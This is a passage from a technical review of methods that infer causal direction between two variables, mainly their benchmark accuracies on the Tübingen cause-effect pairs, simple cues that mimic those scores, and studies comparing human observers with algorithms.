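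By the same arithmetic, someone who tosses a coin for each of 37 sources will get 25 or more right only about 2 percent of the time, so a single method, chosen in advance, needs about 68 percent to differ significantly from chance at the usual 5 percent level. Testing many methods requires a higher threshold, because some will score well by chance. With 37 methods, the standard correction (dividing the 5 percent by the number of methods) raises the threshold to 29 of the 37 sources, or 78 percent.

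### The 2016 evaluation

Mooij and colleagues compared 37 methods on the 95 pairs in which both variables are single numbers, in an evaluation whose final version appeared in 2016. The original additive noise test, scored by the p-value of HSIC, had a weighted accuracy of 63 ± 10 percent and an AUC of 0.74 ± 0.05. The version that uses entropies estimated from the frequency spectrum had a higher accuracy, 69 ± 10 percent, but a lower AUC, 0.68 ± 0.06. Neither difference was significant. The margin of 10 points looks like a 68 percent interval, since a 95 percent interval around 63 percent would extend about 16 points on either side.

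Additive noise methods that assume Gaussian distributions did little better than chance. The original versions of IGCI beat chance but fell well short of the roughly 80 percent accuracy their developers reported in 2012. Mooij and colleagues suggest that the larger collection and the more cautious weights explain the drop.

No method passed the corrected significance test. Mooij and colleagues estimated that an accuracy of 65 percent would need about 120 independent pairs to be significant, and they considered collecting more data a higher priority than developing more methods. Since then, researchers have added eight pairs to the collection and continued to develop new methods.

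### Results from 2026

Four papers from 2026 report new comparisons, each with its own rules:

- Stienstra uses 102 pairs with one cause, one effect and at least 50 measurements. Every method has to decide every pair, ties count as wrong, and nobody may tune a method on the benchmark. SLOPE is an exception to the common set, because it ran on the 100 pairs supplied with its own software.
- Blöbaum and colleagues, who developed FoundCause, also use 102 pairs but give half a point for a pair without a decision. They ran the competing methods themselves and did not tune any of them to individual data sets.
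- Brogueira and Figueiredo, who developed RDMDL, ran 17 other methods from public code, using the original authors' programs for most of them. They left out one method with public code because it trains on the Tübingen pairs.
- Daniušis, who developed the Dirichlet energy method, uses 99 pairs. Daniušis ran LOCI and RECI, but for QCCD, GRCI, IGCI and the additive noise test rescored decisions that other researchers had already published.

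The table gives weighted accuracies in percent. SLOPPY, a later method by the developers of SLOPE, uses regularised regression, which penalises complicated curves.

| Method | Stienstra | Blöbaum and colleagues | Brogueira and Figueiredo | Daniušis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise test | – | – | 60.4 | 62.0 |
| LOCI | – | – | 61.5 | 62.1 |
| GRCI | – | – | – | 81.6 |
| HECI | – | 68.9 | 70.5 | – |
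| QCCD | – | – | 69.6 | 77.1 |
| IGCI, uniform reference | 66.1 | – | – | 68.0 |
| IGCI, Gaussian reference | 54.5 | – | 60.9 | 56.3 |
| RECI | 70.7 | 63.7 | 70.5 | 73.6 or 65.6 |
| SLOPE | 77.2 | – | 73.3 | – |
| SLOPPY | – | 69.8 | 72.6 | – |
| RDMDL | – | – | 71.9 | – |
| File compression | 74.7 | – | – | – |
| Dirichlet energy | – | – | – | 67.8 |
| CDFM | – | 57.4 | – | – |
| FoundCause | – | 68.4 | – | – |

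(Brogueira and Figueiredo do not name the reference distribution for IGCI in their results, but its scores on simulated pairs match the Gaussian version.)

Most entries lie between 60 and 77 percent. The additive noise test scores 60.4 and 62.0, very close to its 63 percent in 2016, so that figure seems stable. The highest entry, 81.6 for GRCI, needs some caution because it comes from published decisions, and Brogueira and Figueiredo warn that GRCI requires training on the benchmark. The 82 percent for GRCI in their own appendix is the same result, since they copied it from the paper on LOCI, whose authors also distributed the decisions that Daniušis rescored.

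RECI's scores range from 63.7 to 73.6 percent, mostly because the teams fitted different curves. Stienstra used a constant plus a squared term, and Blöbaum and colleagues used polynomials of degree three. Daniušis got 73.6 percent with a constant plus a cubic term and 65.6 with polynomials of up to degree nine. Patrick Blöbaum is the first author of both the RECI and FoundCause papers, so the low figure of 63.7 did not come from a rival team that misunderstood the method. Scores differ even when teams use the same software. Brogueira and Figueiredo got 70.5 percent with the package whose default version of RECI gave Daniušis 73.6, possibly because they used a different selection of pairs.

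QCCD's accuracy varies even more, from 69.6 percent when Brogueira and Figueiredo ran it to 77.1 percent when Daniušis rescored published decisions. In Brogueira and Figueiredo's tests, RECI is slightly more accurate than QCCD, but a table that combined the 77.1 percent for QCCD with the 70.5 percent for RECI would make QCCD look clearly better.

### When the choice of measure changes the winner

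Blöbaum and colleagues report accuracy with and without weights, and the order of the methods changes:

| Method | Unweighted accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 76.5 | 68.4 |
| CDFM | 67.6 | 57.4 |
| SLOPPY | 60.3 | 69.8 |
| HECI | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| RECI | 58.8 | 63.7 |

FoundCause leads by a wide margin when every pair counts equally, but falls slightly behind SLOPPY and HECI when pairs are weighted. Its mistakes must be concentrated on pairs with large weights, which come from sources with few pairs. For example, eight pairs relate the latitude of a country's capital to its life expectancy, for women and men in four periods. Getting all eight right adds 7.8 points to a method's unweighted accuracy but only about 1.8 points to its weighted accuracy.

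Weighted accuracy is the better guide to how a method will do on a data set from a new source. FoundCause, SLOPPY and HECI are effectively tied on this measure, because the 1.4 points between them equal about half the weight of one source. FoundCause's score may also be inflated, because its training data were "Tübingen-like".

The ranking of methods also depends on whether they are compared by accuracy, AUC or AUDRC. In Brogueira and Figueiredo's results, SLOPE has the highest accuracy, at 73.3 percent against 71.9 for RDMDL, while RDMDL leads on AUC (0.820 against 0.805) and, very slightly, on AUDRC. RDMDL's lead depends on its default rule for histograms. With the three other rules they tried, its AUC is about 0.75 and its accuracy 67 to 68 percent.

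Two methods can have similar accuracy overall but differ widely on the pairs they are most confident about. LOCI is right for 61.5 percent of the weighted pairs and IGCI for 60.9 percent, but LOCI's AUDRC is 49.5 percent and IGCI's is 73.3 percent. A user who kept only the most confident answers would do much better with IGCI, because LOCI's confident decisions are no better than coin tosses.

A method's accuracy on simulated pairs is a poor guide to its accuracy on real ones. Among the eleven methods that Daniušis compared, LOCI had the highest average accuracy on the twelve mostly simulated collections, at 86.1 percent, and RECI with the cubic term had the lowest. On the real Tübingen pairs, RECI came third, with 73.6 percent, and LOCI came seventh, with 62.1 percent.

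### How some published figures came to be too high

Researchers usually compare a new method with scores copied from earlier papers, even though those papers used different pairs, weights and rules. Stienstra, whose paper is mainly about this problem, set out to apply one strict set of rules to every method. An AI coding agent did the programming and analysis, and Stienstra's own compression method is among the methods compared, but some of the corrections are easy to check.

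Marx and Vreeken report an accuracy of 82.4 percent for SLOPE. Their program gives no direction for pairs that fail its significance test. When Stienstra used the program's setting for a forced decision, the accuracy was 77.2 percent. Scoring the stored results only on the pairs for which SLOPE had given a direction produced 81.7 percent, close to the published figure.

SLOPE had abstained on only two of the 100 pairs, but those two could explain the 4.5-point difference. If each was the only pair from its source, together they make up about 5.4 percent of the total weight. If SLOPE also gets both wrong when forced to decide, leaving them out raises the score from 77.2 percent to 77.2/0.946, or 81.6 percent.

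The higher figure is a fair measure of SLOPE's accuracy on the pairs it decided, but it isn't comparable with the score of a method that was required to decide every pair.

**Choosing a model on the test pairs.** RECI's developers tried several ways of splitting the data for fitting and testing, kept the model that performed best on the test data, and highlighted the type of curve that scored highest. They reported 70.7 percent accuracy for that type, and Stienstra's two implementations gave 69.9 and 70.9 percent. When Stienstra fixed the type of curve in advance, accuracy fell to between 63 and 65 percent.

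Stienstra's main figure for RECI comes from the type of curve that had already done best on real pairs, which breaks the paper's own rule against tuning. The lower figure is a fairer estimate of the accuracy a new user can expect, and it is close to the 63.7 percent that Blöbaum and colleagues obtained with one fixed type of curve.

If ten methods decided by separate coin tosses for each of 37 sources, the best would score about 63 percent on average. Picking the best of ten versions of one method raises the score less, because the versions make many of the same decisions, but it still raises it somewhat.

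Other papers often quote an accuracy of 77.5 percent for RECI, but Stienstra could not find that figure for RECI in the original paper. The nearest is 77.72 percent, which is for the additive noise test on a collection of simulated pairs. A miscopied number like this can persist for years when authors copy comparison tables from earlier papers.

Even when researchers run all the methods themselves, a small mistake can ruin the results for somebody else's method. Stienstra reports that RECI's accuracy drops to chance with a very flexible curve or with variables scaled to variance 1. RECI's developers found that this scaling reduced accuracy only slightly, so other details of the implementation probably matter too.

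### Which differences survive a significance test

Two methods tested on the same pairs call for a paired test. McNemar's test ignores the pairs on which both methods are right or both are wrong, and asks whether the remaining ones favour one method more than a fair coin would. Stienstra applied it to SLOPE and the compression method on the 100 pairs they shared:

| | SLOPE right | SLOPE wrong |
|---|---|---|
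| Compression right | 53 | 14 |
| Compression wrong | 20 | 13 |

The two methods disagree on 34 pairs, and SLOPE is right on 20 of them. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 39 percent of the time, so there is no good evidence that SLOPE is better. For good evidence, one method would have to be right on at least 24 of the 34, which would put it 14 points ahead in unweighted accuracy. Differences of two or three points, which decide the order of methods in most published tables, are far too small for this collection to confirm.

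A few larger differences are statistically significant. FoundCause is right for 78 of the 102 pairs and RECI for 60, and McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.04 for this difference however much their mistakes overlap. CDFM is right for 69 pairs, and FoundCause's lead over it would be significant only if the two networks gave different answers for at most 17 pairs. But the test treats every pair as independent. In weighted accuracy, FoundCause is less than five points ahead of RECI, which is well within the margin of error.

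Daniušis used another paired test to compare the Dirichlet energy method with a version that keeps the original values instead of converting them to ranks. The version with ranks was more accurate, with an unweighted accuracy of 68.4 percent against 58.6 percent (p = 0.041). That difference is only just significant, and this is one comparison among many possible ones.

Daniušis also gives a 95 percent interval for each method's weighted accuracy, and most of them overlap. GRCI's interval, 70 to 90 percent, is entirely above the 43 to 68 percent for IGCI with the Gaussian reference. QCCD, RECI, the Dirichlet energy method and IGCI with the uniform reference have intervals above 50 percent, so each beats chance when considered alone. The intervals for LOCI and the additive noise test both start at 49 percent, so neither is significantly better than chance. After correcting for the eleven methods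 compared, the results for the Dirichlet energy method and IGCI with the uniform reference would no longer be significant.

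## How much of the accuracy simple cues can reproduce

Most of the methods in the previous section are right about 60 to 77 percent of the time on the Tübingen pairs. One way to interpret these scores is to see how little information about a pair is needed to match them. If a rule that ignores the relation between X and Y does as well as a method that models it in detail, a good score is weak evidence that the modelling works.

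The simplest rule ignores the measurements and always chooses the more common direction. Because the cause is in the same position in most of the files, *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) reports that this rule would get 72.2 percent of the 108 pairs right. That is higher than the unweighted accuracy of most methods. A program that picks one fixed direction when its scores tie can therefore gain or lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to the data. Mooij and colleagues swapped the columns of some pairs to balance the two directions. The method in *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* trains one neural network in each direction and prefers the direction in which training converges faster. It scored 96 percent on the 108 pairs, far above every other method, although it fails in the paper's own simulations when the function is not injective. Running it again with the columns in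 random order would show whether their position contributes to this score.

### Spread as a fraction of range

The next rule uses each variable separately. Divide its standard deviation by its range, the distance from its lowest value to its highest, and take the variable with the smaller result as the effect. Five invented flats are enough to show the calculation:

| | Floor area (m²) | Monthly rent (euros) |
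|---|---|---|
| Flat 1 | 30 | 500 |
| Flat 2 | 50 | 900 |
| Flat 3 | 70 | 1000 |
| Flat 4 | 90 | 1100 |
| Flat 5 | 110 | 1500 |
| Standard deviation | 28.3 | 322.5 |
| Range | 80 | 1000 |
| Standard deviation / range | 0.354 | 0.322 |

Rent has the smaller ratio, so the rule correctly labels it the effect. But the rule does not use which rent belongs to which flat, so it would give the same answer if the rents were shuffled at random.

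This is a version of IGCI, the method that takes the variable with the lower entropy as the effect. With the uniform reference, the user first scales both variables to run from 0 to 1, which divides each standard deviation by the range. If one then estimates entropy as though each variable were Gaussian, the entropy is a constant plus the logarithm of the standard deviation. The constants cancel, which leaves

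C(X → Y) = log( [SD(Y) / range(Y)] / [SD(X) / range(X)] ).

For the flats the score is −0.09, and a negative score means that X causes Y. (With the Gaussian reference, which scales both variables to variance 1, the same estimate would give a tie for every pair.)

Mooij and colleagues found this to be one of the best versions of IGCI on the Tübingen pairs. It was about as accurate as the original slope formula but, unlike that formula, was robust to small changes in the data. It did no better than chance on their simulated pairs. They called the success of some IGCI versions on the real pairs "somewhat of a mystery".

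The rule could work for at least one causal reason. When an effect is the sum of a cause and independent noise, its range is the sum of their ranges, but its standard deviation is less than the sum of their standard deviations, because high values of one often coincide with low values of the other. If X and E are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, the ratio of standard deviation to range is 0.289 for X and 0.204 for Y = X + E, so the rule finds the right direction. But if X is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and Y = X² exactly, the ratios are 0.289 and 0.298, so the rule gets the direction wrong, while IGCI with exact entropies gets it right.

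The range is also sensitive to outliers. Among 1000 flats spread evenly between 30 and 110 m², the ratio for floor area is 0.289. Adding one penthouse of 400 m² would lower it to 0.07.

Preprocessing brings the same cue into other methods. RECI scales both variables to the range 0 to 1 and picks as the effect the variable it predicts with the smaller error. A straight line explains the same share ρ² of the variance in both directions, so each error is (1 − ρ²) times the scaled variance of the predicted variable. With straight lines, RECI is therefore exactly the spread-to-range rule. Fitting curves adds information about the relation, but the errors still depend on the scaled variances.

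### Sorting and compressing

Stienstra's compression rule does use the relation, although it fits no curve. It has these steps:

1. Scale each variable to run from its minimum to its maximum and round it to one of 256 levels.
2. Sort the rows by X, read off the values of Y in that order, and replace them by the differences between neighbours.
3. Compress the differences with bz2, an ordinary file compressor, and record the length of the result in bytes.
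4. Divide by the length obtained from Y in the file's original order, to allow for some variables being easier to compress than others.
5. Repeat with X and Y swapped. The direction with the smaller ratio wins.

If Y is a smooth function of X plus a little noise, sorting by X puts similar values of Y next to each other. The differences between neighbouring Y values are then small and repetitive, so they compress well. Sorting by Y may not put similar values of X together, for example when the function is a parabola.

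Stienstra fixed the settings before running the benchmark. The rule was right for 68 of the 102 pairs (66.7 percent), and its weighted accuracy was 74.7 percent. It takes about a millisecond per pair.

Compression alone does not explain the result. *Causal Discovery and Classification Using Lempel-Ziv Complexity* (2024) used a different measure from the same family and got 50.8 percent accuracy on 104 pairs. Even replacing bz2 with lzma, another standard compressor, caused ties on 24.5 percent of the pairs, because lzma adds so much fixed overhead to short files.

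The rule's accuracy varied with the number of distinct values each variable had. In a third of the pairs, the coarser variable had between 15 and 50 distinct values, and the rule was right for only 42 percent of these pairs. When both variables had more than 50, it was right nearly 80 percent of the time. Stienstra's explanation is that sorting a variable with few values produces long runs of equal values, which the compressor rewards too much.

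In a test on artificial categories, half of the pairs had many causes leading to the same effect, just as many towns share one country. In the other half, one cause could lead to many effects, just as one country contains many towns. The compression rule always labelled the variable with fewer categories as the effect, so it was right for every pair of the first kind and wrong for every pair of the second. SLOPE got only the second kind right.

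The rule also needs a lot of data. Its accuracy was at chance with about 30 data points and between 55 and 61 percent with larger samples of up to 250. Adding 10 percent noise lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points. On three of the simulated collections by Mooij and colleagues, the rule's accuracy was 58, 68 and 68 percent.

The method's most revealing failure was on noise-free data. Stienstra predicted about 50 percent accuracy when an invertible function links the variables exactly, because neither order should then compress better. The average was 27.6 percent. Accuracy was 78 percent for tanh and 0 for a cubic, while a straight line always produced ties. Rounding a curved relation to 256 levels evidently creates a difference between the directions when in theory there should be none. Stienstra concludes that the score mixes a real signal with an artefact of rounding and shape,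 and describes the method as an empirical heuristic.

Step 4 has another possible weakness, which follows from the formula. If a file lists its rows in order of the cause, the cause compresses very well in the original order, and dividing by its short compressed length makes the wrong direction look bad. The rule would give the right direction because of the row order. Shuffling the rows first would remove this risk.

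### Coarsely recorded causes

According to Brogueira and Figueiredo, the Tübingen collection is known for having more discrete causes than effects. For example, ages are in whole years, and the highway pair records only whether a day was a working day. 1cademy's *Biased Assessment Due to Artifacts in Data*, a page of study notes, calls this an artificial asymmetry and says the data for the 2013 cause-effect challenge were designed to correct for it. Contestants could still use such cues. Fonollosa's entry had 21 basic features, including the number of distinct values in each variable, and 11 of the 21 described only the sample size or a single variable.

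The simplest test would be to call the variable with fewer distinct values the cause and count how often that is right. Published results tend to mix this cue with others. The nearest substitute comes from Brogueira and Figueiredo's RDMDL, whose cost for describing the supposed cause favours coarse variables as causes. Their breakdown of the decisions makes it possible to work out the weighted accuracy of that cost alone, and of the cost of the mechanism alone:

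| Histogram rule | Cost of the cause only | Cost of the mechanism only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman–Diaconis (the default) | 75.0 | 64.2 | 71.9 |
| Scott | 68.9 | 64.1 | 67.4 |
| Sturges or Rice | 63.7 | 64.2 | 68.0 |

With the default histogram rule, a score that doesn't use the relation between X and Y is right for 75 percent of the weighted pairs, slightly more than SLOPE's 73.3 percent in the same paper. Adding the relation to the score lowers its accuracy. The default rule's lead over the other histogram rules suggests some luck, but even the lowest figure in that column is above the additive noise test's 60.4 percent.

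Coarseness explains only part of this. Brogueira and Figueiredo repeated the test on pairs in which both variables had at least a third as many distinct values as there were data points. On these pairs, which make up 39 percent of the total weight, the full method had an AUC of 0.845 and the cost of the cause alone had an AUC of 0.73, well above chance. However, the filter is loose, because a variable that repeats most of its values three times can still pass it and be paired with one that has no repeated values.

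Results from two older methods confirm that repeated values carry a lot of information. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) treats every number as a label, so 3.1 is no closer to 3.2 than to 50, and the method can use only how often each value and each pair of values occurs. It was right for about 67 percent of 95 pairs, and for all of the 22 percent on which it was most confident. *Entropic Causal Inference* also discards the values and keeps only their probabilities, and it reports performance on real data similar to that of additive noise methods.

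The spread-to-range rule does not depend on coarse recording. It kept its accuracy in a robustness test where Mooij and colleagues merged values of the finer variable until both variables had the same number of distinct values.

### Removing scale and shape

Replacing every value by its rank gives both variables the same even spread, so a method can no longer use their marginal distributions to tell cause from effect. If the method remains accurate, its accuracy must come from the relation between the variables.

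Replacing values with ranks lowers the compression rule's accuracy by 16 points, to about 59 percent, so much of its success on the real pairs depends on the shapes of the separate distributions. The Dirichlet energy method, by contrast, did better with ranks on the Tübingen pairs. In the comparison by Daniušis, the version with ranks was about ten points more accurate than the version that kept the variables' shapes, and the gap was slightly larger in weighted accuracy (67.8 against 56.2 percent). Over twelve mostly simulated collections, removing shape made no significant difference (77.6 against 76.2 percent).

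The relation between the variables carries enough information to infer direction with roughly 68 percent accuracy, even without the marginal distributions. How much the distributions add depends on how a method uses them.

The control by Daniušis that scored above 90 percent on simulated pairs with additive, location-scale or multiplied noise ignores the relation between the two variables. It standardises each variable, adds up the similarities between all pairs of its values, and takes the variable with the smaller total as the cause. On the Tübingen pairs it was right for only 26.3 percent, or 34.5 percent with weights. Reversing its answers would give about 74 percent, or 65 with weights, as good as many published methods. This is not a fair estimate of what the rule can do, because nobody could have known in advance that the Tübingen pairs required the reversal. But it does show that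 the variables' separate distributions hold a strong signal in both the simulated and the Tübingen pairs, and that the signal points in opposite directions.

### Traces of causation or habits of a collection

These cues may be real traces of causation. According to IGCI's theory, a mechanism adds irregularities to the distribution of its effect, and added noise is another reason for the spread-to-range rule to work. A simulation by Brogueira and Figueiredo offers some support. It contains no discrete variables, and they scaled every variable from 0 to 1 so that methods could not exploit arbitrary differences in size. IGCI, RECI and SLOPE scored 68.5, 70.6 and 70.6 percent on it, close to their scores on the Tübingen pairs. Brogueira and Figueiredo had weighted the simulated mechanisms to produce that match, but with equal weights the three methods did slightly better, at about 73 percent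 each. Methods can therefore reach such scores without coarsely recorded data. But the simulation doesn't show that real effects get their shapes in the same way, because Brogueira and Figueiredo chose smooth distributions for the causes and passed them through curves such as logarithms, where IGCI was right 94 percent of the time.

The cues may instead reflect how people assembled and recorded 37 data sets. The collectors wanted pairs whose direction was obvious, and the cause in such pairs is often something like age, date or altitude. People record age in whole years by convention, and they measure at regular intervals for convenience, which spreads the times evenly. Neither practice depends on what age or time causes. Daniušis's control fits this explanation, because a general law about the shapes of causes and effects should not reverse between collections. But the simulated pairs have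 peculiarities of their own, so the reversal shows only that at least one of the two collections is unrepresentative.

An intermediate possibility is that people everywhere tend to record causes more coarsely than effects. The cue would then keep working on new data of the same kind, but it would fail without warning when an instrument records both variables to six digits.

On present evidence, the coarseness cue seems to come mostly from how the data were recorded. The spread-to-range rule is harder to judge, because it has a plausible mechanism and still works when both variables are rounded equally, but fails on simulated pairs. Either way, scores that use each variable separately can reach a weighted accuracy in the low seventies, so a method with that accuracy may have learned nothing from the relation between the variables. Developers could easily check this by shuffling one column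 of every pair and running the method again. Any accuracy above 50 percent would then come from the marginal distributions.

An experiment could decide between the two readings, but shuffling would not, because the marginal distributions could also contain a trace of causation. The experimenter would set the cause, such as the starting speed of a ball on a track, and record both variables with equal precision. They would do this once with evenly spaced speeds and once with most speeds near the middle and a few at the extremes. The causal direction is the same both times, so if a rule's answer changes, the change comes from the experimenter's choice of speeds.

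Observational data allow a similar comparison when the same quantity is a cause in one pair and an effect in another. Temperature, for example, is the effect in its pair with altitude and the cause in its pair with ozone. If a cue reflects how temperature is usually recorded, it should be similar in both pairs, but if it reflects causation, it should change with temperature's role.

The most direct test would use a new collection of pairs from new sources, with directions established by experiment where possible. Every rule would be fixed beforehand, including whether its cue marks the cause or the effect. The collection would not have to be very large. For a single rule whose true accuracy is 70 percent, about 47 independent pairs would give an 80 percent chance of showing that it beats a coin toss at the 5 percent significance level. A rule with 65 percent accuracy would need about 85.

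## People and algorithms tested on the same data

A person looking at an unlabelled scatterplot has the same information as a program that reads the two columns, and may also rely on simple cues. Researchers have rarely compared people and programs on the same data, but two 2019 studies did, one with scatterplots and the other with a moving dot.

### Judging unlabelled scatterplots

In *Understanding Human Judgments of Causality*, Kazama, Suhara and colleagues (2019) showed scatterplots of sixty pairs of variables from the 2013 cause-effect challenge to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker first saw nine examples with the correct answer, three for each possibility: A causes B, B causes A, or neither. The worker then judged one of five sets of twelve new plots. Sixty people judged each set. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

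For each set, Kazama and colleagues ranked the workers by accuracy and dropped the bottom third, to exclude people who had not tried. They split the rest by accuracy into "experts" and "non-experts" and took each group's most common answer as its answer.

They compared the workers with convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image-recognition network, which received the plots reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. One network learned from the other 3,990 pairs in the data. A variant kept that network's image-processing layers but learned to choose between the three answers from nine labelled examples. Two more networks had layers trained on pictures of handwritten digits instead.

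| | Plots right, out of 60 | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Network with cause-effect layers, 3,990 labels | 39 | 65.0 |
| Workers, "experts" | 36 | 60.0 |
| Network with digit layers, nine labels | 30 | 50.0 |
| Network with digit layers, 3,990 labels | 28 | 46.7 |
| Network with cause-effect layers, nine labels | 27 | 45.0 |
| Workers, "non-experts" | 26 | 43.3 |

Kazama and colleagues scored the experts on the same plots they had used to select them for accuracy. This may be why some people appeared to learn almost as much from nine examples as a network did from thousands. If all sixty workers had guessed at random, the luckiest twenty would still have averaged about 48 percent on their twelve plots. Combining their votes would have raised this to about 80 percent, because the right answer would have been the group's most popular one on most plots.

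The real experts scored lower than that, presumably because a misleading plot leads people to make the same mistake, which a vote cannot correct. The published figures do not show how much of the 60 percent is skill. Choosing the experts on one set of plots and scoring them on another would have shown this.

The non-experts are a better guide to ordinary ability, because the middle twenty of sixty random guessers would score close to 33 percent. The non-experts scored 43.3 percent, which is six more correct plots than expected from guessing. With sixty plots, the 95 percent margin of error is about 12 points, so even this difference may be luck.

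A three-way score also combines the ability to recognise whether a pair has a causal direction with the ability to tell which direction it is. About a third of the plots had no causal direction. Someone who couldn't tell cause from effect, but who recognised all of those plots and guessed the direction of the rest, would be right 67 percent of the time, more often than the experts or any of the networks. Recognising them all would be hard because some of these pairs share a confounder, but others are independent and look like shapeless clouds. Kazama and colleagues report only the totals, so readers can't tell how often the workers got the direction right.

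The best network's lead over the experts is also very small. Kazama and colleagues give a correlation of 0.33 between the plots that the two got right, which is enough to reconstruct the overlap:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts right | 28 | 8 |
| Experts wrong | 11 | 13 |

They differ on 19 plots, and a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 11 to 8 about 65 percent of the time. The experts were right on 16 plots that the network with cause-effect layers and nine labels got wrong, and the network was right on 7 that the experts got wrong. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 9 percent of the time. So even a 15-point lead is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and this calculation doesn't account for how the experts were chosen.

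Kazama and colleagues also use these correlations to argue that experts represent the plots internally much as the best network does, while non-experts resemble the network with digit layers and nine labels. The evidence is weak. The experts' correlations with the four networks range from 0.20 to 0.33, and each has a margin of error of roughly 0.25 because it is based on sixty plots. Some plots are also easier than others for any judge, which produces a positive correlation even between judges with nothing else in common.

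None of this shows whether people notice the asymmetry in the noise that additive noise methods use. León-Villagrá and Lucas (2017) set out to test this in *Identifying Causal Direction in the Two-Variable Case*, asking whether people can use assumptions about the relation between a cause and the noise in its effect when they have no prior knowledge, interventions or third variable. But their publication is a one-paragraph abstract without a method or results, and no fuller report seems to exist.

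### A dot that moves forwards or backwards in time

Meding, Janzing and colleagues (2019) ran a better-controlled experiment in *Perceiving the arrow of time in autoregressive motion*. They generated all the data themselves, so they knew which asymmetry it contained, and there were only two possible answers.

Their observers watched a dot jump left and right along a horizontal line. In about half of the trials they saw the movement in its original order, and in the others they saw it reversed. In the original order, the position at time t is

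xₜ = 0.4xₜ₋₁ + 0.2xₜ₋₂ + 0.1xₜ₋₃ + 0.05xₜ₋₄ + εₜ.

The weights add up to 0.75, so without noise the dot would drift back to the centre. The noise ε pushes it away again, and each push is independent of all earlier positions. This is an additive noise model in which earlier positions are the causes and the next position is the effect.

Cause and effect here are the same quantity at different times, so they have the same distribution. A rule based on each variable separately, such as dividing its spread by its range, would therefore be unable to tell which is the cause.

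A simplified version shows where the asymmetry comes from. Let

xₜ = 0.5xₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where a coin toss makes each push either +1 or −1. Over a long run, the positions spread evenly between −2 and 2. Forwards, the residual is +1 or −1 with equal chance wherever the dot was before. Backwards, the best line for predicting the earlier position from the later one also has slope 0.5, but its residual depends entirely on the later position. If the dot is now at 1.75, it must have come from 1.5, because the only alternative is 5.5, which is out of range. The backward residual at 1.75 is therefore always 1.5 − 0.875 = 0.625. At 0.1, the dot must have come from −1.8, and the residual is always −1.85.

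In *Detecting the Direction of Causal Time Series*, Peters, Janzing and colleagues (2009) based a test on this asymmetry. It works like the additive noise test for two variables, except that it fits an autoregressive model, which predicts each value from earlier ones, to both the series and its reverse. They proved that with unlimited data the test finds the right order for linear series unless the noise is Gaussian. Meding and colleagues used a version they call the residual-dependence algorithm, which measures dependence with HSIC and always outputs a direction.

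### Harmless and dangerous bacteria

Meding and colleagues varied the difficulty by changing the shape of the noise. For each push they drew a Gaussian number Y, raised its size to a power r and kept its sign. If r is 4, the sizes 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.06, 1 and 16, so most pushes are tiny and a few are huge. If r is 0.1, they become 0.93, 1 and 1.07, so nearly all pushes have about the same size and the distribution has two humps, one on each side of zero. They then rescaled the noise to have the same variance for every r. The noise is Gaussian when r is 1, so the task gets harder as r approaches 1. They used seven two-humped distributions, seven peaked ones, the Gaussian, and a uniform distribution with smoothed edges.

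The observers did not know that the task was about time. Meding and colleagues told them that the dots were bacteria and asked them to distinguish harmless ones (green) from dangerous ones (red) by their movement. Green stood for forward movement and red for reversed. The supplement to an earlier draft of *Perceiving the arrow of time in autoregressive motion* describes the procedure. Observers first watched ten examples in which the dot already had its colour. In the trials that counted, the dot was white until the observer answered, then turned green or red to show whether the answer was right. A full sequence had 100 positions and lasted 25 seconds.

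Seventeen people began the experiment, and seven failed the screening, which required at least 67.5 percent correct on blocks of 40 easy trials. Six of the seven failed on peaked noise. Meding and colleagues suspect that these six were not concentrating and missed the rare large pushes, the only useful events in such a sequence.

The other ten each judged 640 sequences. Meding and colleagues gave the same sequences to the residual-dependence algorithm and three other programs. One was a small neural network trained on 30,000 labelled series for each kind of noise. Another was an "ideal observer", which is given the equation and the noise distribution and calculates which direction makes the sequence more probable. The last was a simple rule written in five lines of code. The first two columns of numbers show the value of r at which each was right 75 percent of the time. Values closer to 1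 are better.

| | Two-humped noise | Peaked noise | Accuracy with uniform noise (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 0.87 | 1.18 | 97 |
| Neural network | 0.85 | 1.19 | 96 |
| Residual-dependence algorithm | 0.64 | 1.48 | 70 |
| Five-line rule | 0.67 | 1.52 | 75 |
| People | 0.67 | 1.62 | 50 |

People can evidently tell which variable is the cause if the noise is far enough from Gaussian. They did about as well as the algorithm when the noise was two-humped and perhaps slightly worse when it was peaked, although the three best observers at least matched it there.

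### The five-line rule

The rule finds the moment when the dot is furthest from the centre and compares the jumps just before and after it.

Suppose the dot in the simplified version starts at 0 and receives the pushes +1, +1, +1, −1 and +1:

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | – | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Position | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | −0.125 | 0.94 |

The dot moved 0.25 to reach its furthest position, 1.75, and 1.875 when it left. With two-humped noise, the rule gives "forwards" when the larger jump comes after the furthest point, which is correct here. If the sequence runs in reverse, the jump of 1.875 comes first and the rule correctly gives "backwards".

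The reason is that pushes of equal size can take the dot far out only in several steps, each shorter than the last. A push in the opposite direction then combines with the pull towards the centre to produce one large jump. In the simplified version, the rule is always right unless the furthest position is the first or last in the sequence. If that position is x, on the positive side, the jump before it is 2 − x and the jump after it is 1 + x/2, so the second jump is larger whenever x is more than 2/3. If x were less than 2/3, the dot would have come from a position further out, so x could not be the furthest.

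Peaked noise reverses the pattern. If the dot rests at 0, receives a single push of 4 and then hardly any noise, its positions are 0, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. The jump before the furthest point is 4 and the jump after it is 2, so with this noise a larger jump before the furthest point means that the sequence runs forwards. The rule works only for someone who knows which kind of noise is present or has seen labelled examples. The residual-dependence algorithm needs neither that knowledge nor the examples, because independent residuals indicate the forward direction for both kinds of noise.

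According to the earlier draft, some observers told Meding and colleagues that the colours seemed to have been swapped when the noise changed between the two days of the experiment. We would expect this if they were watching for large jumps rather than sensing whether the noise was independent. The neural network had the same problem. After training on one kind of noise, it scored below chance on the other, and in extreme cases it got every sequence wrong.

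Meding and colleagues also tried the rule on EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain, and it found the right order 60 percent of the time.

### How many positions each one needs

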